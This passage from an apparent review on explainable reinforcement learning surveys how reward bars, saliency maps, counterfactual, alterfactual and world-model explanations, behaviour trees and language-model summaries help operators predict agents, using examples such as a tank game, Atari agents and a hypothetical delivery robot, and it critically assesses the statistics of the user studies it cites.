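Unlike Septon and colleagues, Anderson and colleagues asked people to predict what an agent would do in a new situation. These were the 124 people whose reasons for their predictions appear earlier. The agent controlled a tank at the centre of a map with four quadrants. At each of 14 decisions, it had to attack an object in one quadrant, such as a fort, a town or another tank. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damaging friends, and it carried its remaining health over to the next map.

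The participants were students, and most had played strategy games. The researchers divided them into four groups of about 30. After each prediction, one group saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps, one saw both and one saw neither. At the end, participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers gave most of the marks for four ideas: that the agent acted consistently, that it maximised its score, that it attacked enemies rather than friends, and that it preferred large, healthy targets.

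People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005), but those who saw only one did not. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen bars gave significantly better descriptions than those who had not (p = 0.012), while the benefit of saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086). Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was maximising its score, 36 had seen the bars. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Ten of the 15 people who wrote this had seen the maps.

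Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. No group clearly improved over the 14 decisions, and each group had the highest accuracy at some of them. At four decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right, which left little room for explanations to improve accuracy. At two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. At one of these two, everyone who saw only the bars was wrong.

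The bars seemed most useful when an enemy tank was present. At all three decisions involving enemy tanks, both groups with bars predicted better than either group without them. The agent ignored enemy tanks, even one attacking a friendly city, unless it had no other enemy to attack. Many participants expected it to defend the city, as a human player might. The bars offered a clue that it would not, because the agent's six kinds of reward covered forts, towns and cities but not tanks. One participant with bars wrote that destroying an enemy base would earn more points than destroying a tank.

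The numbers are small, however. At the hardest of the three decisions, 19 people predicted correctly, and about 13 of them had seen bars. If bars made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in six. The pattern was consistent across the three decisions, which makes an effect more likely, but the researchers noticed it after looking at the results.

The bars also exposed a flaw in the agent that Anderson and colleagues called "paranoia". The agent predicted large losses from damaging its friends, even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned with SARSA, so its estimates reflected the random attacks it made on friends during training. After training, it seemed to attack friends only when it had no other option. The false expectation could still affect its choices, because expecting to hurt friends on later maps lowers the estimated value of surviving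 to reach them. Only eight people described this flaw, all of them from the group that saw the bars, and they made up about one in eight of that group.

### When the screen holds too much

Participants who saw the bars had 24 to read, one for each of the six kinds of reward at each of the four possible targets. Those who saw both explanations could also look at five saliency maps for each bar, or 120 maps in all. One of them wrote that it was "confusing all around to figure out the main factor".

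Anderson and colleagues measured this burden with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. Among the groups that had seen an explanation, people with bars reported significantly more mental demand than people with only saliency maps (p = 0.007), a difference of about half a standard deviation. In an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) also looked at time. At every decision, having both explanations added more time than the sum of what bars alone and saliency maps alone added. People with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

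The effect on accuracy is less clear. People who saw both explanations made the worst predictions at the sixth, ninth and eleventh decisions, where people who saw neither made the best. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to overload. But one of the four groups has to come last at each decision, so any group would come last at three or four of the 14 by chance. The evidence from time and mental demand is stronger, though part of the burden came from the study's design, because the group with both explanations saw several rows of saliency maps, while the group with only saliency maps saw one.

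Other research has found similar drawbacks. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews a study of 100 people in which longer explanations, with more repetition and more separate ideas, slowed people down and left them less satisfied. It also describes a study in which people who received more relevant information spent longer on the task but performed no better.

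But two explanations can work well together if each is simple. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) trained agents on the same highway with three kinds of reward. Some participants saw bars for the agent's chosen action and its second choice, some saw a video of where each action would lead, and some saw both. Among 115 people, the average share of correct judgements about the agents' priorities was 0.64 with both, 0.45 with bars, 0.42 with videos, and 0.31 with an ordinary summary. In a second experiment, 49 people tried all three kinds of explanation, and the combination again did best.

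Participants here had only six bars to read and could go back to the explanations while answering. The video also showed the events that the points stood for, which the bars did not. The combination of bars and video helped people most, yet 53% of those in the second experiment ranked it last, and one called it "too confusing". A team that chose its display by asking people which they preferred would have rejected it.

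Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people call up explanations when they want them, since many decisions need none. This would reduce the burden, but operators who are wrong about an agent may not realise they need help. In the tank study, for example, many people were wrongly sure that the agent would defend a friendly city. A display could start with the two or three largest difference bars, leave the rest a click away, and open the full set automatically after the operator makes a wrong prediction.

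### From priorities to predictions

To predict a choice, an operator needs to know how much the agent values each outcome and how much of each outcome it expects from each option. The operator can learn the values from the bars shown for past choices, but has to work out the expected outcomes for each new situation.

This is easy with the delivery robot, because an operator who knows that *w* is 3.5 can predict its choice from the number of people and the length of the detour. The tank's expected gains are much harder to estimate, because they depend on how much health it will have left and on what the next map contains. A participant could know exactly how many points a destroyed fort was worth and still be unable to tell which fort the tank would attack.

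Rules of thumb are a poor substitute for this calculation. The agent usually preferred healthy targets, and participants earned credit for writing this in their descriptions. At the sixth decision, however, it attacked the enemy with the lowest health. One participant with both explanations applied the rule, among others, and predicted the wrong target, while a participant with no explanations guessed correctly.

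Bars therefore suit agents with a few distinct kinds of reward, in situations where the operator can judge each option's likely outcomes. Delivery routes, schedules and simple driving decisions are good candidates. If an agent's choices depend on a long and uncertain future, the operator will also need a forecast of what each option leads to, such as Amitai and colleagues' videos. Bars don't work for a language model that has no reward function to divide into parts.

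Even with the simple robot, an operator can misread the bars if the robot has miscounted. On the delivery where a glass door hid two of the three people from its sensors, the bars would have shown −3.5 for people on the short route and −4 for the delay on the long one. An operator still learning *w* would divide 3.5 by three people and get about 1.2, far below the true value. But an operator who already knew that *w* is 3.5 could tell from the same bar that the robot had counted only one person.

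## Showing the situation as the agent perceives it

A glass door hides people from the delivery robot only occasionally, but the robot may also have permanent blind spots. Suppose its scanner sweeps the corridor 1.4 metres above the floor, so the beam passes over the head of anyone sitting on a bench. One person is standing and another is sitting on the short route, and the long route takes five minutes longer. An operator who knows that *w* is 3.5 counts two people and predicts the long route, because 3.5 × 2 is more than five. The robot detects only one person and takes the short route. An operator who remembers the robot taking a five-minute detour around two standing people will make the same mistake.

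The opposite mismatch can also occur. If a coat stand is tall enough to break the beam, the robot will count it as a person and take a five-minute detour to avoid one person and a coat stand. Lage and colleagues' participants made mistakes because they compared features that their agent ignored, such as the centre of the screen. Here the operator uses sensible features, but the robot can't detect them.

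People can reason from another's point of view, but they may not do so routinely. Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues analysed how people explained their predictions of players' goals in two video games (*Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, 2024). Observers often contrasted what they thought should happen with what the player was likely to do. The researchers noticed this when a plan had failed or was poor. Operators may likewise consider the robot's view of the corridor only after it does something odd.

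Human-factors researchers study this kind of knowledge as situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. To predict the robot, an operator has to know that it has detected one person (perception), that avoiding this person is worth 3.5 minutes to it (comprehension), and that it will therefore not take a five-minute detour (projection). A forward prediction test measures projection, but a wrong answer can come from a mistake at any level.

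*Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* reproduces Endsley's list of typical errors, which includes missing data at the first level and over-reliance on default values at the second. Both apply to the operator, who cannot see the robot's count and assumes by default that the robot detects everyone a person would see.

### How a saliency map works

Saliency maps are the best-known attempt to show what an agent takes into account. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make them by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time:

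1. Give the agent the original frame and record its raw scores for each action, from which it calculates the probability of taking that action.
2. Blur a patch centred on the point (*i*, *j*). If the patch contains a ball, the agent becomes less certain where the ball is.
3. Give the agent the blurred frame, leaving earlier frames unchanged, and record the new scores.
4. Calculate the saliency of the patch, S(*i*, *j*) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖², where u(I) and u(I′) are the lists of scores for the original and blurred frames.
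5. Repeat this for patches centred on every fifth pixel, and colour the areas with high values.

Covering a patch with a grey square would be simpler, but the square's own edges and colour can change the output regardless of what it hides.

Suppose the delivery robot works from an image of the corridor and uses its Q-values as scores. With one person detected and a five-minute detour, the short route scores −13.5 and the long route −15. If blurring the standing person stops the robot from detecting them, the short route's score rises to −10, so the blurred patch has a saliency of ½ × 3.5², or about 6.1. Blurring the seated person doesn't change the scores. The map therefore highlights only the standing person, which could alert the operator that the robot is missing the seated one.

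However, the map leaves out much of what the operator needs to make a prediction. Squaring the difference removes its sign, so a robot that gained 3.5 points for greeting each person would produce the same map. The highlighted person also doesn't change the route here, because the robot prefers the short route with or without them. If the display gives every map the same maximum brightness, the maps for robots with a *w* of 1 and a *w* of 3.5 also look alike. The dark patch is ambiguous too, because the robot may have missed the seated person or detected them and given them no weight.

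Saliency maps are also ambiguous for agents that learn Q-values. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that each Q-value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is. A patch can therefore stand out because it raises or lowers the Q-values of all actions, even if it doesn't affect which one the agent chooses.

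### Catching an agent that relies on the wrong thing

The best evidence for saliency maps comes from agents that perform well for a bad reason. Greydanus and colleagues deliberately trained such agents. In three Atari games, they added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the move a strong expert agent was most likely to make, then trained agents to copy the expert. They trained control agents in the same way but filled the hint pixels with random values. All the agents scored at least as well as the human baselines. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed a clear difference in every game.

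The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The number who correctly judged the control agent's strategy to be more robust rose from 11 to 18. With the maps, about two thirds said that the other agent relied mainly on the hint pixels. Everyone saw the videos in the same order, so watching twice may have helped, but students who changed their minds generally said this was because they saw the agent attend to "the green dots". Someone who knows that the agent relies on the hints can predict that it will play badly if they disappear, although the researchers did not ask for such predictions.

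Maps can also point to the cause of poor play. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that their unsuccessful Ms. Pac-Man agents did not track the ghosts. This led them to check the rewards, and they found that the agent received zero, not a penalty, when a ghost caught it. Saulières describes another study in which agents' attention maps became more like human players' visual attention during training, so a mismatch with human attention may help identify failures.

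### Does the map reflect the decision?

People can easily read too much into a saliency map. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that 11 papers had supported with saliency maps. Only three of the claims had any further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims using versions of Atari games in which they could change the situation directly. One claim concerned Breakout, where strong agents are known for knocking a tunnel through a wall of bricks and sending the ball through it. The map highlighted the area around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, it weakened when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right,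 so it depended heavily on location.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. The researchers altered the score display in four ways, for example by freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The alterations reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, but the score's saliency hardly changed. A viewer of the maps could have seen that the score mattered, but not which alterations would reduce the reward most. The third claim, that enemies became more salient as they came closer, seemed true to people watching the game, but the measurements showed no meaningful relationship.

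Part of the problem is that blurring produces images that never occur in the game, so an agent's response to them may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but can't confirm them. The hint-pixel experiment fits this view, because the researchers already knew what the agents relied on. If a map suggests that the delivery robot ignores seated people, the operator should check by sending it past the same person twice, once seated and once standing.

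### Adding saliency maps to policy summaries

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested whether saliency maps add anything to well-chosen clips. They trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man. One received the game's normal rewards, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one received the normal rewards plus an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

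The study had 133 participants in four groups. They watched five clips of each agent, chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and two of the groups also saw saliency maps, shown as green highlighting. The researchers ranked moments by the gap between the best Q-value and the second-best, rather than the lowest. Two of the agents strongly avoided some of the nine joystick moves, so the lowest Q-value in a state might have been arbitrary.

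They made the maps by layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the Q-value of the chosen action and divides it among the neurons that contributed to it, working back through the neural network layer by layer to the pixels. Their version followed only the largest contributor through most of the image-processing layers, to keep the highlighted area small.

For each agent, participants described its strategy and chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to it, such as ghosts or power pills. They gained points for objects related to the agent's goal or its main source of information and lost points for others. They then picked the better player from each pair of agents, as in Amir and Amir's study.

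| What participants saw | Object score | Correct choice of agent | Satisfaction in the strategy task (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random clips with maps | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

The choice of clips mattered much more than the maps. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved the object scores, both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p < 0.001), and significantly improved the choice of agent when there were no maps (p = 0.014). The maps made no significant difference to any measure in the table. Their effect was closest to significance for the choice of agent among people who saw random clips (p = 0.062). Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the average score for written descriptions was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without, but this difference was not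 significant either (p = 0.088).

With random clips, the maps may even have made people worse at picking the important objects, since the average score fell by half. The researchers tested only whether maps helped (p = 0.965), which implies a p-value of about 0.035 for a test of harm. The result may be due to chance, because nobody predicted it and it is one of several comparisons.

Several things explain why the maps added so little. Fewer than a third of the reasons participants gave in the strategy task mentioned the highlighting, so many participants seem to have ignored it. The highlighting was also hard to follow in a moving video, and people didn't always know what it meant. In pilot studies, some thought widely spread attention was a sign of a better agent, when it meant the agent hadn't yet learned what was important.

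The agents also relied mainly on the area around Pac-Man, whatever their goals. Participants who saw the maps mentioned this area more often, so they learned something about what the agents took in. But the maps could not show them how the agents' goals differed.

Huber and colleagues also found a technical problem when they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, to see whether the maps changed. The maps depended on the learned weights overall, but not enough on the final layers, which turn the processed image into Q-values. As a result, the maps did not distinguish well between actions. A map that looks much the same whichever action it is meant to explain can hardly help an operator predict which one the agent will take.

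People who had studied AI or done research in it seemed to get more from the maps. When asked to choose an agent, they averaged 2.5 correct answers out of three with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and maps, and 1.6 with the clips alone. These averages come from only four and five people, respectively, so a larger study would be needed to confirm the difference.

### Showing what doesn't matter

An operator who assumes that the robot detects seated people needs to learn that they make no difference. Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022), in *Alterfactual Explanations The Relevance of Irrelevance for Explaining AI Systems*, propose showing this directly. An alterfactual explanation changes an input as much as possible without affecting the decision. Formally, for a model M and an input *x*, it is the input *a* that is farthest from *x* while

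M(*a*) = M(*x*) and d(*a*, B) = d(*x*, B),

where B is the boundary at which the model's decision changes and d(*x*, B) is the distance of *x* from it. The second condition rules out changes that bring the model closer to a different decision. For the delivery robot, an alterfactual might show the same corridor with 20 people on the benches and the robot still taking the short route. It would be hard to miss the blind spot after seeing that.

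Mertes and colleagues tested the idea with an imaginary AI that detected forged historical documents. The AI classed a document as forged if it had 50 words or fewer, or if it had 51 to 150 words and the parchment was light or medium in colour. The year of creation never mattered. For a 40-word document on dark parchment from 150 BC, one group of participants saw an alterfactual with 40 words on light parchment from AD 200. A second group saw a counterfactual, the smallest change that would reverse the decision, which here was an increase to 51 words. A third group saw both explanations, and a fourth saw neither.

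The 113 participants predicted the AI's verdict on eight documents and then rated how relevant each feature was. Prediction accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.217). People who saw only alterfactuals understood the features' relevance significantly better than each of the other groups, mainly because they did better on parchment colour. Those who saw both kinds did worse than those who saw only alterfactuals, perhaps because there was too much to take in.

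These comparisons are less reliable than one would expect from a study of 113 people. The researchers moved anyone who never opened an explanation into the group without explanations, so the groups were no longer randomly assigned. The satisfaction test appears to include only 45 people across the three groups with explanations, or about 15 in each. With so few, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in prediction.

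Alterfactuals also might not improve prediction much because they only show people what is irrelevant. People who know that the year is irrelevant can ignore it, but they still have to discover that the verdict changes at 50 words. Likewise, an operator who learns that seated people don't count still needs to know *w*.

### Giving the operator only what they lack

Operators already know most of the facts behind an agent's decision, so a full explanation would mostly repeat what they know. In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) propose that an agent give only the fact or rule that the user probably lacks or disagrees with.

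The paper's example is a household robot that leaves a birthday cake on the patio. "The cake needs to stay cool" is true, but the user already knows that and would have put it in the fridge or the hallway. One user may not realise that the cake is too big for the fridge, and another may not know how cool it is outside, so they need different explanations of the same action.

The robot records how much evidence it has that the user shares each of its beliefs. The evidence is strongest for a fact the user stated, weaker for one the robot knows the user has perceived, and weaker still for one the user merely went along with in the past. When the user asks for an explanation, the robot chooses the belief for which this evidence is weakest. The method requires an agent that reasons with explicit facts and rules, and Spillner and colleagues have not tested it on users.

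The method suits cases in which the robot has information that the operator lacks. It would probably fail with the seated person, because the robot can't report someone it hasn't detected. The robot's most useful report would be that it has counted one person. But if the operator is looking at the same corridor, the robot will assume that they have already seen this, give the fact strong support and leave it out. A safer rule would be to report what the sensors have detected even when the operator seems able to see it.

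### Describing behaviour in subgoals

An agent may choose an action many times a second, while people tend to think in larger steps, such as reaching a checkpoint and then avoiding an obstacle. In *Mental Model Alignment*, Wan, Liu and colleagues convert recordings of an agent into a behaviour tree, a branching diagram of plans, conditions and actions.

Their program first trains a neural network to compress and reconstruct the recordings. It then hides one step at a time and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. The step whose absence worsens reconstruction most across the recordings becomes a subgoal. Recordings that contain it form plan A, which the program divides into the steps before the subgoal, the subgoal itself and the steps after it. The remaining recordings form plan B, for when the subgoal is out of reach. The program repeats this within each part, then prunes branches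 to keep the tree small.

Wan and colleagues compared their method with three others on six Atari games. Ten participants answered single-choice questions about the explanations. They got 85% right with the new method's trees and 65% to 75% with the alternatives, and reported the least mental effort with the trees. The paper gives no significance tests, and the questions tested factual understanding rather than whether participants could predict what the agent would do in a new situation.

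The pruning could also remove what an operator most needs. The paper describes backup plans as worth keeping, but the program gives plan B branches a higher priority for deletion, so a tree for the delivery robot might keep its usual route and lose the detour. Better subgoals also wouldn't reveal the blind spot if the tree had a branch for "people in the corridor", because the operator would still count the people on the benches among them.

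### Evidence on prediction

None of these displays has clearly improved people's predictions of an agent that acts over a series of steps. Saliency maps gave no clear advantage in Anderson and colleagues' tank study or, according to Huber and colleagues' review, in a similar test by Iyer and colleagues. They did improve predictions of image classifiers in studies by Alqaraawi and colleagues and by Selvaraju and colleagues, but participants were still right only about 60% of the time. Classifiers are probably easier to predict this way because the highlighted object is often the answer, whereas an agent can respond to the same object in many ways.

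| Display | Level of awareness it mainly supports | Evidence on predicting the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Perception | Gains with image classifiers, no clear gain with agents |
| Alterfactual explanation | Perception, and some comprehension | No significant gain with an imaginary classifier |
| Facts or rules the operator lacks | Perception for a fact, comprehension for a rule | Proposal only |
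| Behaviour tree with subgoals | Comprehension, and potentially projection | Not tested |

For the delivery robot, a simpler display might work better than any of these. It would show a camera image of the corridor with a box around each person the robot has detected, and the robot's count of people beside the image. The operator could see at once that the seated person has no box, and could use the count and *w* to predict the route.

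A team could test such a display with pairs of corridors that differ only in whether a person is sitting or standing. If the detour takes three minutes, the robot will take the long route around one standing person and the short route past one seated person. Operators should predict the robot's route in each corridor without seeing the boxes. Those who still think the robot sees everyone will predict the long route both times.

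## Explaining why the agent did not act otherwise

Operators tend to ask why when an agent does something unexpected, and they usually have an alternative in mind. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Hilton, who held that every "why" question contains an implicit "rather than". An operator who asks why a delivery robot took the long route probably wants to know why it didn't take the short one.

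Researchers call the alternative action the "foil". A contrastive explanation gives the reasons the agent chose its action over the foil. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the agent to choose the foil.

### Finding where the choice changes

Suppose the robot, whose *w* is still 3.5, takes a four-minute detour to avoid two people. A contrastive explanation might read, "I took the long route instead of the short one because avoiding two people was worth more than four minutes." This is true, but it shows only that *w* is above 2, which the operator could already infer from the route. A counterfactual explanation might read, "I would have taken the short route if there had been only one person." This also shows that *w* is at most 4, so the operator can predict that the robot won't make a five-minute detour around one person. The operator couldn't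 have predicted that from the route alone.

How much a counterfactual adds depends on what it changes and where the choice switches.

| Delivery (robot took the long route) | The route alone shows | "I would have taken the short route..." | Together they show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, 4-minute detour | *w* above 2 | "with one person fewer" | *w* above 2 and at most 4 |
| Three people, 3-minute detour | *w* above 1 | "only if nobody had been there" | *w* above 3 |
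| Two people, 4-minute detour | *w* above 2 | "only if the detour had taken seven minutes or more" | *w* is 3.5 |

The headcount can change only by whole people, so changing it leaves a range of possible values for the ratio. The last explanation changes the minutes instead, which can vary continuously, so it gives the exact ratio, as reward bars would.

A counterfactual can help people predict a robot's choices even if nobody could bring it about, as long as the situation it describes might come up another day. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of robotics research, argues that it makes little sense for a robot's explanation to ask people to change the robot's situation. An operator can't remove a person from a corridor, for example, but knowing what the robot would have done if the corridor had been empty can still help the operator predict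 what it will do when it is.

The operator and the robot must also count the same people. Suppose the robot passes one standing and one seated person but detects only one of them. It takes the short route because the detour would add five minutes, and it explains, "I would have taken the long route with one more person." An operator who counts two people will conclude that the robot would make a five-minute detour for three people but not for two, so *w* is at most 2.5. In fact, the robot would make the detour for two people, so *w* is above 2.5. Adding "I counted one person" to the explanation would prevent the mistake.

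### Comparing the two paths

To answer "why not?", a program has to work out what would have happened if the agent had taken the other action. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, do this with extra models called influence predictors, which learn alongside the agent without changing it:

1. During training, one predictor for each source of reward *c* learns how strongly that source influences each state and action. It moves its estimate towards |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′), where r_c is the reward just received from that source and U_c is the predictor's own estimate for the next state. The absolute value makes penalties count as strong influences too.
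2. The operator names an alternative action. A simulator plays out the agent's path, and then the path the agent would follow after being forced to take the alternative.
3. The program averages each predictor's estimates along each path.
4. It puts the sources that differ into a sentence. For example, the sentence might explain that going up "feels safer" because the way down passes close to dangerous blue obstacles.

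The estimates resemble the Q-values behind reward bars, but they measure something slightly different. Because of the "max" in step 1, the predictor for a penalty is calculated as if the agent headed straight for that penalty. It measures how much danger is within reach, which can be high even on a path that the agent would follow safely. The sentence also contains no quantities, so for the delivery robot it would show that people make the short route less attractive, but not how many extra minutes the robot would spend to avoid them.

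Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested whether people could predict how an agent would cross a small grid to a green square. Some of the coloured objects on the grid were dangerous, but the 81 participants didn't know which. Each participant first guessed whether the agent would go up or down, and the researchers then chose the dangerous objects so that every guess was wrong. Participants saw the right answer, most of them with some kind of explanation, and made two more predictions on new grids.

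Of the people who saw the new explanations, 86% got both predictions right, compared with 67% of those who saw the agent's average Q-values for the two paths, 63% of those who saw a map of its estimated values and 55% of those who saw no explanation. Only the difference between the new explanations (18 of 21 people) and no explanation (11 of 20) was statistically significant. The new explanations were also the only ones that named the dangerous objects. A plain notice that blue squares were dangerous might have worked just as well, so the experiment can't show that contrasting the two paths helped.

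A second experiment, with 96 people, used a simplified version of Minecraft in which an agent called Jade gathered materials and made tools to reach a diamond. The researchers replaced the game's pictures with unrelated ones so that knowing Minecraft wouldn't help.

| What participants saw | Correct before the explanation | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential Explanation | 41% | 72% |
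| Agent's estimated value for each option | 28% | 28% |
| Right answer only | 38% | 34% |

The improvement was significant, although each person made only one prediction after the explanation. A typical explanation listed what Jade would prioritise next if she went to one forest or the other. People then had to predict a follow-up action, so they may have been able to find the answer in the list. One participant complained that the descriptions "explain what Jade [the agent] is doing, but not necessarily why".

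Operators may also want to ask about more than a single action. *TalkToAgent* can hold an alternative action for a chosen period, simulate a change in behaviour that the operator describes, or substitute a different control strategy. For the delivery robot, substituting a strategy that always takes the short route could show how many more people it would pass in a week.

### Tracing causes to the agent's goals

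*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) builds answers to "why not?" questions from a diagram of causes and effects. The paper uses an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. A designer draws arrows between the quantities that affect one another and labels each arrow with an action. For example, building supply depots lets the agent have more units, which can destroy more enemy units. As the agent trains, the program fits equations that estimate the size of each effect.

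Suppose someone asks why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks. The program follows the arrows from each action to the agent's goals, uses the equations to estimate the conditions that would favour the barracks, and keeps only the quantities that differ between the two cases. In the paper's example, the agent has one supply depot and would need three before a barracks became the better choice. The resulting explanation is that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The explanation omits the program's estimate of three depots, which is what someone predicting the agent would most want to know.

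In a study of 120 people, those who saw these explanations predicted the agent's actions significantly better than those who saw either of two alternatives. They were also significantly more satisfied with the explanations, but the effect on trust was not significant, according to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of the field.

The benefit was less clear in a later experiment. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the equations describe the game and not the agent's policy, so they explain why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it. These reasons differ when the agent has learned something false. If poor Q-values make the delivery robot avoid an empty corridor every morning, an explanation based on how corridors work will not reveal this behavior.

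The paper's alternative starts with a decision tree that imitates the agent. To explain why the agent didn't build a barracks, the program changes the current situation just enough to cross one of the tree's thresholds. For example, an agent with three barracks may build a supply depot because the tree checks whether it has more than two. Lowering the number to 1.99 makes the tree choose another barracks, so the program gives the number of barracks as the reason. The explanation also names a later action that the current one makes possible, such as training marines in order to attack. The researchers added this because people often mentioned future actions in their own written explanations of the agent's behaviour.

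Ninety people then watched agents in three scenarios, with a different kind of explanation in each. For each scenario they answered four questions about new situations, choosing from three actions and "I don't know". The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Decision tree and later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight an enemy | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Rescue a missing unit | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
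| Build something together with the agent | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The causal explanations came close to a clear benefit only in the first scenario, where the difference was significant if all 120 answers in each group are treated as independent (p = 0.019) but not in a t-test on people's scores (p = 0.056). People given the newer explanations did better than people given none in all three scenarios, but significantly better than people given the causal ones only in the third. That scenario asked participants what they themselves would do next to help the agent, so it didn't test prediction directly. The newer explanations also differed from the causal ones in two ways, the decision tree and the later action, which may not have contributed equally.

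### Showing the world the agent expected

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, answer "why not?" with a picture. Some agents learn a world model, which predicts what state will follow if they take a given action. Singh and colleagues add a reverse world model, which predicts what state came before:

1. The operator names the action they wanted.
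2. The ordinary world model predicts the state that this action would have led to.
3. The reverse model works back from that state and action to the situation that should have preceded them.
4. The operator sees this situation as an image and can compare it with the real one.

If an operator asks why the delivery robot didn't take the short route, the image might show the same corridor with one person instead of two. The reverse model learns from the agent's training experience, played backwards, so its images reflect the situations in which the agent took each action during training. The paper doesn't describe giving the image back to the agent to check that it would now choose the action the operator asked about. Without that check, the image could show a typical situation for the short route, such as an empty corridor, rather than the nearest one in which the robot would switch.

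The researchers tested the pictures with 70 people and a simulated robot that made coffee from odd ingredients such as lava. They deliberately trained the robot so narrowly that small changes to its surroundings made it fail. Participants watched four failures and had to identify which object the researchers had changed and how. There were 16 possible answers, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw what the robot had expected at each snapshot.

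| Change to the robot's surroundings | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The odds of a correct answer were 5.12 times as high with the pictures. People who saw them also reported more satisfaction and trust and less mental effort, and took no longer to answer. The hardest failure was the robot's dependence on something irrelevant to its task. Operators are especially likely to mispredict such an agent, because nothing about the task suggests the dependence.

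Singh and colleagues measured diagnosis in this study and didn't ask people to predict what the robot would do, although someone who learns that it needs a particular object in place could predict that it will fail without that object. The pictures also turned the task into spotting the difference between two images, which may be harder in a busy warehouse than on a small grid. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning have so far been applied only in simplified environments such as grids and Atari games.

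### A language model that explains another agent

All these methods need access to the agent's training or a designer's account of its world. An operator who has only a log of what the agent did could use the method in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). This method trains a decision tree to imitate the agent's recorded choices and finds the path through the tree that leads to the action in question. It translates the conditions on that path into text, which a language model turns into an explanation. The explanation covers why the agent acted as it did and need not mention a foil, but each condition on the path marks a point where the tree's choice could change.

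The tree seems to stop the language model from assuming too much. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. When a move fitted both strategies, GPT-4 tended to assume that the agent was clearing rubble. When the agent was exploring, GPT-4 identified its strategy in none of 20 cases when given only examples of its behaviour, and in 18 of 20 when given the path through the tree. People make a similar mistake when they project their own goals onto an agent.

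Zhang and colleagues then showed 29 participants recordings of these agents. Participants predicted the agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The explanations came from the new method, a language model that saw only examples of behaviour, a fixed template that listed the tree's conditions, or a human expert. Participants predicted significantly better with the new method's explanations than with no explanation, or with those from the examples-only model or the template. The paper gives three odds ratios for these comparisons, but its main text and appendix match them to different comparisons.

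| Odds ratio in favour of the new method | Compared with, in the main text | Compared with, in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 14.15 | Language model with examples only | No explanation |
| 18.14 | Template | Language model with examples only |
| 4.01 | No explanation | Template |

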